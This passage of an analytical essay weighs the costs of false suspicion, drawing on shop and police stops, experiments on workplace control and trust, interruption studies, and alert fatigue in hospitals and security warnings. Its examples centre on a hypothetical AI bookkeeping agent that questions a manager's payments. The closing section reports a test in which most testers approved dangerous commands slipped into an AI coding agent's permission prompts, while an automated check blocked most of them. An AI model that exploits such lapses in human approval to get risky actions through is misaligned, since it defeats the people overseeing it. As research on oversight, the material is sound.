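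Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. Customers who did not know why staff had picked them out could hardly explain that the software had made a mistake. The FTC settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to tell people if it adds them to any similar system or acts against them because of one, and to answer complaints in writing.

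### Police stops that find nothing

False suspicion can lead a shop to refuse to serve you or the police to lock you up. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a man named Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away. He thought they would soon let him go, because he looked different from the man in the CCTV footage and could show that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. They took him into custody anyway. His neighbours saw him leave in handcuffs, and he could not work the next day. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out, and they have now taken another.

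Ordinary police stops affect far more people, and most lead to nothing. In New York, police recorded 685,724 stops in 2011, at the height of the city's "stop and frisk" policy. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which analyses the city's data, found that 88% of them ended without an arrest or summons. After lawsuits and a change of policy, the number of stops fell to 13,459 in 2019, of which 66% ended without an arrest or summons. The number of these fruitless stops therefore fell from about 600,000 a year to fewer than 9,000.

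Police in England and Wales carried out just over half a million stop and searches in the year to March 2024, according to Home Office statistics, and took no further action after about seven in ten. They searched Black people roughly four times as often as white people, relative to population.

These figures are only a rough guide to innocence. Someone with a knife may have dropped it before the officer arrived, and some people police arrest have done nothing wrong. An officer looking for a weapon may also find a little cannabis, and the statistics then count the search as successful. But most people whom police search and send home had nothing to hide.

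### Whether the stops cause the harm

The largest review of how police stops affect people is *Police Stops to Reduce Crime* (2023), by Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues. It was published by the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of social policy research. The review combines 40 studies of pedestrian stops, covering 90,904 people and 20,876 places.

The studies of places support the police's use of stops. Crime fell by 13% in areas with stop programmes relative to areas without them. It also fell by 7% in the surrounding streets, so the programmes did not seem to move crime there.

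The results are much worse in the studies of people. People whom police had stopped had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem and 36% higher odds of a physical health problem than people who had not been stopped. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If 20% of people who have never been stopped have a mental health problem, 46% higher odds would mean about 27% among people who have been stopped, which is still a large difference. People with experience of stops also thought worse of the police and reported committing more crime, by 0.38 and 0.30 standard deviations respectively.

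Petersen and colleagues rated many of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias, but the more rigorous ones did not give significantly different results. The harm seemed greater for young people, and the results may differ between the United States and Europe, but there were too few studies to be sure or to compare racial groups.

The main difficulty in measuring the harm of a stop is that police do not choose people at random. They make more stops in poor neighbourhoods, where people tend to have worse health. Someone in the middle of a mental health crisis may behave in a way that attracts an officer's attention. Someone who breaks the law a lot is likely to meet the police more often. In each case, the people whom police stop would be worse off than others even if the stop did nothing to them. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure.

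*Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men* (Geller, Fagan and colleagues, 2014) offers suggestive but limited evidence from a telephone survey of 1,261 men aged 18 to 26 in New York City, conducted between September 2012 and March 2013. The researchers asked the men how often police had approached them, what the officers had done, whether the encounters had left them with symptoms of trauma, and how anxious they were in general. About 85% of the men said police had stopped them at least once.

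Men who reported more stops also reported more trauma and anxiety. Symptoms were worse among those who described more intrusive encounters, and milder among those who thought the police had treated them fairly. This pattern is what you would expect if stops cause harm, and the questions about trauma asked specifically about the stops. But the researchers interviewed each man only once, so they could not tell whether the stops or the symptoms came first. Anxious men may also remember more stops and rougher officers than calm men do.

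In *The Criminogenic and Psychological Effects of Police Stops on Adolescent Black and Latino Boys* (2019), Del Toro and colleagues surveyed the same boys repeatedly from around age 14 or 15. Boys who reported being stopped by police reported more delinquency 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier delinquency. Psychological distress explained part of the link. Another change in a boy's life shortly before the stop, such as new friends or trouble at home, could still have caused both the stop and the later delinquency.

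These studies make it likely that stops cause some of the harm, especially when the stops are frequent or rough, but the studies don't show how much. They also mix innocent people with guilty ones, so none of their figures isolates the effect of false suspicion. An innocent person may be hurt more by a stop because it is undeserved, or may recover sooner because nothing comes of it.

### Whether bad encounters count for more than good ones

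Police may not be able to make up for a mistaken stop by being polite and helpful in other encounters. In *Asymmetry in the Impact of Encounters with Police* (2006), Skogan argued that a good encounter can't undo the effect of a bad one. He used a survey of Chicago residents to compare people who were satisfied with a recent encounter, people who were dissatisfied and people who had had no contact with the police. A bad experience lowered people's opinion of the police by 4 to 14 times as much as a good one raised it, and he could not distinguish the effect of a good experience from zero. Surveys from several other cities in English-speaking countries showed a similar pattern.

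Skogan's surveys had the same weakness as the interviews in New York. A resident who already dislikes the police may describe an ordinary stop as rude, and the stop will then look like the cause of the dislike.

Later research softened Skogan's conclusion. *Contact and Confidence* (Bradford, Jackson and Stanko, 2009) used surveys of Londoners and also found that bad contacts lowered opinions of the police more than good ones raised them. But people who were happy with how officers had treated them thought somewhat better of the police's fairness and engagement with the community.

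Oliveira, Jackson and colleagues ran a stronger test in Australia for *Are Trustworthiness and Legitimacy "Hard to Win, Easy to Lose"?* (2021). They surveyed the same adults twice and measured how their views changed after they had dealt with the police in between. Bad encounters still counted for more than good ones in people's views of how effective the police were, but the two counted about equally in views of how fair the police were. Experiments that changed what officers say also suggest that a well-handled encounter can improve opinions a little.

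Skogan was probably right that bad encounters with police have more effect than good ones, but he probably overstated the difference, at least where fairness is concerned. His claim that good encounters achieve nothing now looks too strong. It would still be unwise to rely on good encounters to make up for bad ones, because they often happen to different people.

### Where the harm of a stop comes from

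Philosophers have argued about how much of the harm of a police stop comes from the stop itself. The debate began with *Racial Profiling* (2004), in which Risse and Zeckhauser defend some uses of race in deciding whom to stop. They assume, for the sake of argument, that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes at a higher rate and that stopping them more often reduces crime. They do not defend abusive stops, or stopping people far more often than the crime figures could justify.

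Innocent people often find even a brief, civil stop humiliating when the police chose them partly because of race. Risse and Zeckhauser do not deny this, but they attribute most of the hurt to the racism that people already face in jobs, schools and housing, and in their earlier dealings with the police. They argue that the stop hurts because it reminds people of this racism, and that most of the harm would therefore persist even if the police stopped profiling. On their view, the extra harm that profiling adds is fairly small, and a reduction in crime could outweigh it.

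This point has some merit. Police stop far more men than women, yet few men take it as an insult to their sex. The difference must lie in the background, because an officer can use the same words to both.

Lever (2005) replied in *Why Racial Profiling Is Hard to Justify* that background racism makes profiling worse. In a society that already associates Black people with crime, the police publicly confirm the association each time they act on it. That gives other people a reason to keep believing it and reminds Black people of their lower standing. On this view, the stop is one way the racism continues, so the harms of the two can't be measured separately.

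Under a comparable principle in injury law, if you carelessly knock over a man with brittle bones, you are liable for his fractures even if a healthier man would only have been bruised. His condition explains why the harm was so great, but you still caused it. Byron Long's mental health was fragile before B&M's employee called him a thief, but hardly anyone would say that most of his distress was therefore somebody else's doing. Risse and Zeckhauser could answer that they are asking how much good ending profiling would do, not who is to blame. But if stops hurt people more when the background is bad, ending them also does more good there.

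*Racial Profiling and a Reasonable Sense of Inferior Political Status* (Hosein 2018) makes a different objection, that profiling can give people good reason to believe they count for less as citizens. People cannot see into officials' minds, so they have to judge their standing from how the state treats them. Someone whose group has long been treated badly can reasonably see profiling as a continuation of that treatment. Hosein thinks the state owes it to its citizens not to give them good grounds for that belief. Profiling can wrong people in this way even if the officer is polite and the policy has no racist motive.

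If Hosein is right, the harm of profiling is more than hurt feelings, and an explanation at the roadside will not remove it. His argument depends on a history of unequal treatment and on the state's special duty to its citizens, so it applies much less clearly to a private company, and hardly at all to a single mistaken question that isn't part of a pattern.

The shop cases suggest that neither side is completely right. Shipton's account of what happened to Long does not mention race, and Rajah's complaint in the Independent is about being thrown out without an explanation, yet both men were badly upset. Being singled out, disbelieved and sent away in public can evidently hurt a great deal even without group stigma, though stigma can make the harm worse and spread it to people who were never stopped.

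### What made these encounters harmful

Five features recur in these cases. Each can occur without the others, whether the encounter is with a guard, an officer or an AI agent.

- Publicity. B&M's employee called Long a thief in front of other shoppers, and Choudhury's neighbours saw the handcuffs. An apology usually reaches only the person who was accused, while the onlookers go on believing what they saw.
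- Power to detain or exclude. Rajah lost his shopping and had to leave before anyone had checked who he was. Staff at Rite Aid searched customers and called the police. In cases like these, the innocent person suffers the penalty first and gets the chance to explain afterwards, if at all.
- Repetition. More than one in twenty of the young men in Geller and colleagues' survey said that police had stopped them over 25 times. A person can put one stop down to bad luck, but after 25 they have good reason to expect another. Records make this worse, as when one wrongful arrest put Choudhury's photograph where it could lead to a second.
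- Group stigma. A Black customer whom a guard follows around a shop may hear a judgement on Black people in general. Others in the same group can feel it without ever being stopped, and researchers who interview only the people who were stopped will miss them.
- Difficulty in clearing oneself. Long needed CCTV footage that the shop controlled, Rajah had to hand over his passport, and Rite Aid's customers did not know that there was a system to complain about. Duff's requirement that a questioner have some idea of what answer would clear the person was not met in any of these shops. The shopper with the receipt could settle the matter on the spot, and walked away smiling.

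## Lost trust and lost time at work

The finance manager has to work with the bookkeeping agent the morning after it raises a mistaken concern, whereas a shop guard may never see a wrongly accused customer again. The mistake can make the manager trust the agent less. It also takes up the manager's time and sometimes delays everyone waiting for the agent to finish.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

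Trusting someone means giving them the power to harm you because you expect they won't use it. The manager trusts the agent by letting it read their email, or by telling it that the company may run short of cash in June.

Reliance requires less than trust. You rely on something if you plan on it working, as the manager does when they leave the agent to match invoices overnight. You can rely on a tax inspector to be thorough without wanting to tell them anything. Compliance is doing what someone asks. A manager who sends the board's approval within five minutes has complied, perhaps only because the supplier is waiting for its money.

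After the agent raises a concern, the manager may answer promptly and keep using it for invoices, but never again tell it anything they don't have to. A developer who measured only replies and hours of use would miss this loss of trust.

### How a small control can backfire

The best-known evidence that distrust does harm at work is an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). Economists call the two players in such games the principal and the agent, but I will call them the boss and the worker to avoid confusion with AI agents, which the experiment did not involve.

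The worker starts with 120 points and the boss with none. The worker decides how many points to give up, and the boss receives two points for each one. Before the worker decides, the boss can either leave the choice open or impose a minimum, and is not charged any points for imposing it. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

Workers gave a substantial amount even when the boss left them free to choose. If they had cared only about their own points, they would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so the boss should always have imposed the minimum. Each worker stated what they would give in both situations, so the researchers could compare the same people with and without control.

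| Minimum available to the boss | Average given when free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A boss who imposed the minimum of 5 therefore earned about 24 points on average, against 50 for a boss who left the worker free. Imposing a minimum of 20 did raise the boss's earnings, because the extra points it forced from selfish workers made up for the drop in generosity among the others. Most of the workers who reacted badly to the control told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw it as a sign of distrust.

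A minimum of 5 doesn't really restrict someone who was going to give 25, so it affects them only through what it implies about them. The finance manager is in a similar position if the agent holds the sixth payment until it sees an approval. An honest manager would never have paid without one, so the hold requires nothing new of them, but they can infer from it that the agent considered that they might pay without approval.

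Later researchers have found weaker effects. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 subjects. They largely confirmed that some workers give less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel what the boss gained by forcing selfish workers to give something.

They also used the original questionnaire to ask their subjects how motivated they would feel in imaginary work situations, and the answers were about as negative as in the original study. To find out why, they ran the game with another 228 subjects who received a flat fee whatever they chose, so that the points were hypothetical. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People seem to resent distrust more in hypothetical situations than when acting on their resentment costs them money.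 Managers would probably exaggerate in the same way if a survey asked how they would react to an AI agent's suspicions.

Giving away points is also not much like work. In *The incentive effects of performance requirements*, Kajackaite and Werner (2015) had people do a real task and found that a minimum requirement made no significant difference to average output.

The original result is therefore real but fragile. Some people do give less to someone who shows distrust, but whether this matters overall depends on how much the control achieves and how much they lose by retaliating. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews earlier research, including experiments in which the hidden costs vanished when workers thought the monitoring was legitimate. In others, even weak monitoring reduced effort between people who had social ties, and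 in some, the most motivated workers reacted worst. The first finding is reassuring for the bookkeeping agent, because the company's approval limit gives it a legitimate reason to ask. The last is less reassuring, because a conscientious manager has more goodwill to lose than a careless one.

### Monitoring and broken rules

Distrust might also make people behave less honestly. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 employees in the United States, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey can't show whether monitoring caused the rule-breaking, since a company with a theft problem has a good reason to install cameras.

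So the researchers ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues propose that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, which made it easier for them to do things they would otherwise have thought wrong. The full paper, *Stripped of agency* (2023), calls this effect paradoxical. It is at least surprising, because surveillance is usually meant to make cheating riskier. The researchers accept that monitoring does deter some acts, such as theft by restaurant workers, when getting caught has immediate consequences.

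Fair treatment weakened the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully an administrator treated the participants and whether they received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat.

Thiel and colleagues studied continuous surveillance, so their results are weak evidence that a single question about five payments would lead an honest manager to steal. But that question may be how the manager first learns that the agent, which they thought of as a clerk, is also checking their conduct. If the proposed mechanism is right, the manager is more likely to start leaving the checking to the agent than to steal. A manager who used to look up every new supplier might stop, assuming the agent would have raised any problem. That assumption would often be mistaken, because the agent can't see the board's papers.

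### When the assistant distrusts the boss

In all of these studies the boss distrusts the worker. The bookkeeping agent instead works for the manager it suspects, and this difference might matter for several reasons.

A manager who feels insulted by an AI agent's question has more power than a worker who resents being set a required minimum of work. The worker can only do less, but the manager can ignore the agent, narrow its access or get rid of it. The manager may also find the question more galling because it comes from an assistant. Junior auditors, though, question senior managers all the time, and this is accepted because they are acting for the company. A manager who sees the agent purely as their own assistant will probably take a concern worse than one who knows that it also enforces the company's payment rules.

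Another difference is that the suspicion comes from a machine. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested whether this matters for ordinary workplace control, in an online experiment with 496 participants, nearly all students. Workers had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to their exact midpoints, and worker and boss each earned 12 points for every success. Under control, a worker who fell short of a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders earned nothing. The boss decided whether to impose the minimum for some pairs, and an algorithm decided for the rest. The algorithm effectively chose at random with equal odds, but participants knew only that it was an algorithm.

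Workers whose boss imposed the minimum placed about 2.4 more sliders per round than workers whose boss left them free, when the average was between 28 and 29. The researchers had expected control to reduce effort. Control by the algorithm made no detectable difference. The result may differ from that of Kosfeld and Falk's game partly because these workers lost 12 points for each slider they left undone to punish the boss, whereas Kosfeld and Falk's workers kept every point they held back. The finance manager is more like the slider workers, since a manager who stops using a helpful agent has to do the bookkeeping some other way.

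The workers' feelings followed a different pattern from their output. When the boss was in charge, they rated their motivation at 4.01 without control and 3.39 with it, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the algorithm was in charge, the ratings were 3.83 and 3.81. At the lowest minimum, workers also rated control as kinder when it came from the algorithm (71 out of 100) than from a person (55). The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' results are a reason to be wary of what people report about their motivation. But the ratings suggest that control hurts less when nobody seems to have chosen it out of mistrust.

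Afterwards, the same pairs played a game that measures trust. The worker received 100 points and could send any number of them to the boss. The experimenters tripled whatever the worker sent, and the boss decided how much to return, if anything. Workers who had been under control were more likely to send nothing, and it made no significant difference whether the boss or the algorithm had imposed the control. The researchers' estimates imply that a typical worker's chance of sending nothing rose from about 5% to about 13%. Only 23 of the 240 workers in that analysis sent nothing, so these percentages are uncertain. The average amount sent did not fall significantly.

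This result suggests that suspicion can still damage trust when it comes from software. The workers were deciding whether to trust the boss, and they seem to have held the control against the boss even in the algorithm's case, when the boss had no say over it. Similarly, a manager who receives a false accusation from an agent might think worse of the colleague who installed it.

The algorithm imposed the minimum at random, so its choice reflected nothing about the worker. The bookkeeping agent, however, has picked out five payments and a home address. A manager may reasonably see that as closer to a deliberate judgement, and react more as workers do to a human boss.

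Finally, an agent gets little credit for restraint. Kosfeld and Falk's workers knew that the boss could have imposed a minimum, and many were generous to a boss who didn't. But the manager never sees the questions that the agent considered and dropped. If the agent looks into 30 unusual payments, finds innocent explanations for 29 and asks about the other, the manager knows only about that one. The agent could fix this by listing the payments it has cleared, but the list would also show the manager how often it checks.

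### Withholding information or switching tools

A manager who has lost trust in the agent could tell it less. They might stop copying it into emails about contracts, move sensitive discussions to the phone, or give it invoices without the background. An innocent manager could do this too, because many people would rather not explain their family's business interests to a program that has already drawn the wrong conclusion.

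Withholding information from the bookkeeping agent is likely to make the problem worse. It suspected the manager because it couldn't see the board's approval. If the manager now withholds other approvals, more legitimate payments will look suspicious and the agent will raise more mistaken concerns. That will give the manager further reason to withhold information.

The other obvious response is to switch to an agent that doesn't ask such questions. The manager would lose little if a rival product did the same work, but the company would lose more, because it would give up a check on its payments without having decided to. Dishonest managers have an even stronger motive to switch. If honest managers also switch out of annoyance, the company can no longer treat a switch as a reason to look closer.

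How often people do either is unknown. The trust game is the nearest evidence, and it points weakly towards switching, since control made a few workers send nothing but did not clearly make the rest send less. But it involved a single anonymous exchange between students, with no more than €2 at stake. A manager who depends on the agent every day may complain when it raises a concern but keep using it as before.

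### What an interruption costs

A concern takes up the manager's time, because they have to answer it and then get back to what they were doing. The interruption may also cause mistakes.

The time spent answering is the easiest part to estimate. Answering might take two minutes if the approval is in a folder the manager knows. If the approval is in the paper minutes of a meeting last March, answering could take an hour and involve the company secretary, who will want to know why the manager needs it.

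Interruptions also cause mistakes, which are easier to overlook. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick occasionally interrupted people during a computer task that required them to keep their place in a sequence of steps. According to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*, the participants were 300 undergraduates. After interruptions that lasted 4.4 seconds on average, they made three times as many sequence errors, such as skipping or repeating a step. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step of the task, doubled the number of these errors.

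Other kinds of error did not increase. The students could still do each step properly once they had begun it, which suggested to Altmann and colleagues that the interruptions had made them lose their place but had not impaired their general attention.

Reading and answering a message about suspicious payments takes longer than 2.8 seconds. If the agent's question arrives while a manager is setting up a new supplier at the bank, just before they check the account number, they may return to the bank's website believing they have already checked it. The agent's question could then lead to a bad payment, which it was meant to prevent. However, a rare error may still be rare after its rate triples, and the bank's software may not let anyone skip a step.

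Interruptions seem to do little harm to some kinds of work. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports an experiment that interrupted people while they gathered information to make a choice. The interruption didn't change how they gathered it, and overall they chose no worse. The results fit the idea that people remember part of what they had learned and build on that when they resume. So a question probably does less harm to a manager comparing insurance quotes than to one halfway through a payment run.

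The interruptions in these experiments were also neutral. A message that hints at fraud gives an honest manager something to be angry about, and they may still be composing a reply in their head an hour later. That would make resuming work slower than it was in the experiments, although none of them tested this.

If the agent can tell what the manager is doing, it can avoid much of this by waiting until they finish. The five payments have already gone out and the sixth is not due for days, so waiting 20 minutes does no harm.

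### Questions that stop the agent's work

When a human colleague asks a question, the main burden falls on the person who has to answer. An AI agent may be hours into a long task when it finds something odd, often at night, when nobody is there to reply. A blocking question stops the whole task until someone answers, while a non-blocking one delays only the steps that depend on the answer.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts the month-end accounts at 8 pm and needs six hours. At 10 pm it reaches the sixth invoice for $9,800. Four hours of work remain, and half an hour of that, mostly the cash forecast, depends on whether this payment goes out. The manager sees the agent's message at 8 am and replies with the approval at 8:05.

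| | No question | Blocking question | Non-blocking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes the work that doesn't depend on the answer | 1:30 am | 11:35 am | 1:30 am |
| Agent finishes everything | 2:00 am | 12:05 pm | 8:35 am |

The blocking and non-blocking questions each take the manager five minutes. But if the directors want the accounts at 9 am, only the blocking question makes the manager miss the deadline.

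An agent that keeps working instead of blocking until it gets a reply saves either the length of the wait or the time taken by the work it can do without the reply, whichever is shorter. Here the wait is ten hours and five minutes, and three and a half hours of work can go ahead, so the company gets its accounts three and a half hours sooner. If the manager had been at their desk and replied in five minutes, the agent would have saved only five minutes. Blocking therefore causes much longer delays at night, when the manager is away, than during the day.

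The delay gets worse when the agent has more than one question. An agent that stops at the first odd invoice doesn't find the second until somebody has dealt with the first. The manager might reply at 8:05, go into a meeting at 9, and come out at 11 to find that the agent stopped again at 9:10. An agent that keeps going can collect its questions and present them together in the morning, which also interrupts the manager once instead of several times. However, people may approve a long list without reading it.

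The agent can't always safely keep working while it waits for an answer. If it suspects that someone has falsified the ledger, nearly all of the remaining work depends on the answer, and any further bookkeeping may rest on false figures. Payments are also hard to undo, so the agent should hold any other payment to the same supplier, and probably any payment to a different supplier at the manager's address, while it continues matching ordinary invoices. It also can't treat silence as approval, because a guilty manager could then get the money by not replying.

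The hold means an honest supplier gets paid at about 8:05 in the morning instead of at night, which few would notice. If the manager is away for two weeks, the delay becomes a real burden, so the agent needs to know who else can confirm the contract. Asking that person would bring someone else into the matter, which the manager may mind more than the delay.

The manager's reaction to the question may also depend on how much work the agent stops. Holding one payment casts doubt only on that payment, but a manager who arrives to find none of the month-end work done could reasonably conclude that the agent no longer trusts any of their instructions. They would also have lost a morning's work.

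## Alert fatigue

The finance manager would probably read every word of a concern if the bookkeeping agent raised only one a year. But if it raised three a day, nearly all about honest payments, the manager would develop alert fatigue and start skimming, and might miss the one about a real fraud.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for doctors and found only one that defined alert fatigue measurably. The reviews more often reported the override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss without acting. This rate can mislead, because a doctor who overrides 95 of 100 alerts may have read them all and found those 95 irrelevant. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses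 from a baseline.

### Three causes of alert fatigue

Habituation is an automatic weakening of the response to something that keeps recurring, like no longer hearing the trains after a month of living beside a railway. If every concern arrives in the same grey box, the manager will notice the box less each week, even if the messages are always important.

Learned discounting happens when people learn from experience that an alarm is usually false and give it less weight. This can be reasonable. Suppose checking a message properly takes $5 worth of a manager's time, and catching a real fraud saves the company $10,000. Checking is worthwhile only if at least one message in 2,000 is about a real fraud, because 2,000 checks cost $10,000. If the system is less accurate than that, it is reasonable for the manager to ignore it. But one in 2,000 is a low threshold, so someone who ignores alarms about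 serious harm may well be discounting them too much.

Overload happens when too many warnings arrive at once, or when the work is so complex that people can't tell important warnings from trivial ones. A doctor who opens a patient's file and finds nine reminders may miss the one that matters, even on their first day with the software.

| Cause | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls with repetition even if the warnings are accurate, and recovers after a break or a change in appearance | Vary how the warning looks, or show it less often |
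| Learned discounting | Attention follows accuracy, so people keep heeding a frequent alarm that is usually right | Send fewer false alarms |
| Overload | Attention falls when many warnings arrive together, and recovers when the load drops | Send fewer warnings at a time, and simplify the work around them |

The wrong remedy can waste effort or make things worse. If managers ignore concerns because 99 in 100 are mistaken, showing alerts in a brighter colour will at best get them to read more mistaken concerns. The causes are hard to tell apart because a system that sends many alerts usually also repeats them and is usually wrong about most of them. A falling response rate could therefore come from the volume, the repetition or the errors.

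### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software can warn doctors that two drugs interact or that a patient has an allergy. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated the rate at 90%.

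Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or doctors check the overrides against guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. Some of those put patients at risk of seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

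A doctor can correctly override an alert without reading it. If nine in ten alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses them all unread will be right 90% of the time, and their overrides will differ from a careful doctor's only on the relevant alerts. The override rate therefore shows that the alerts are a poor way to influence doctors, but it doesn't measure alert fatigue.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) investigated what causes the overrides, using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at community health centres in and around New York City. The software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

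Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. In this model the reductions multiply, so a clinician who gets four reminders per visit would accept them at about a third of the rate of a clinician who gets one. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

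Ancker and colleagues tested habituation separately by following six new reminders from the month they first appeared. If clinicians were habituating, they should have accepted each one most often at the start. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in older patients showed that pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

These results point to overload and learned discounting rather than habituation. Ancker and colleagues don't separate those two causes, because they treat uninformative alerts as one source of overload. Acceptance fell as reminders per visit rose, which looks like overload. The effect of repeats could be overload, learned discounting or good sense, since a clinician who has already decided against a test for a patient has little reason to reconsider it a month later. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode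 88% of its repeats.

The evidence against habituation is weaker than it looks, because these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year and may have learned to ignore the format before the six new ones were added. Other studies have found that responses to alerts decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, which covered 18 months at a large hospital, reports that override rates rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports a slower change at two academic medical centres, where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

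People keep heeding some alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024. Learned discounting would predict this continued attention, because these alerts are rare and specific to the patient.

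Hospitals that remove irrelevant alerts see lower override rates. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after such a change. Pharmacists could have been reading the remaining alerts more carefully, but the rate could also have fallen without that, because switching off the alerts that everybody overrides lowers the average.

### Security warnings on computers and phones

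The best evidence for habituation comes from research on security warnings. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues combined brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments in *Tuning out security warnings* (2018). In the laboratory, they showed people warnings over a working week and measured their attention.

Attention dropped steeply over five days, although it partly recovered overnight. In the field, people who received permission warnings for three weeks heeded them much less by the end.

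The decline in the field could have been learned discounting, since people may have found that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. To test for habituation, Vance and colleagues showed some people warnings that looked different each time. Their adherence fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. The changing warnings were no more accurate than the ordinary ones, so learned discounting doesn't explain the difference. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that slight changes in appearance got people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

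Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment showing that people who see many ordinary notifications pay less attention to security warnings. This may happen even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the problem. Routine permission prompts could therefore make the finance manager less attentive to the agent's concerns before it has raised any, especially if prompts and concerns appear in the same box with the same buttons.

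Records of how people respond to real browser warnings are harder to interpret. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that people were least likely to heed the most common warning about insecure connections, and took this as a sign of fatigue. But very common warnings are often very inaccurate, so people might have been right to ignore this one.

### False tornado warnings

Tornado warnings make it easier to study learned discounting separately from habituation and overload, because most households get too few warnings for those two to be likely. But the warnings are often false alarms. In 2008, no tornado touched down in the area and period covered by about three-quarters of those the US National Weather Service issued.

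In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared U.S. tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

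If that is right, people can die because they have learned to discount warnings. However, Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that earlier research had found little evidence of a false-alarm effect. Their study compared places, so it doesn't show that anyone heard a warning and ignored it because of past false alarms. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as how many people live in mobile homes. And for false alarms to have this effect, residents would need some sense of how accurate their local warnings were, but most people don't keep count. The effect is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

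### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In August 2026, Anthropic decided to start most users in "auto mode" instead, in which an automated check reviews the commands and blocks risky ones. It published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

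Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed.

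Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits alert fatigue, and both habituation and learned discounting could produce it. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row may have become habituated to the prompt, and also has good evidence that the next command will be harmless. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, in which case part of the drop comes from differences between testers rather than changes in their attention.

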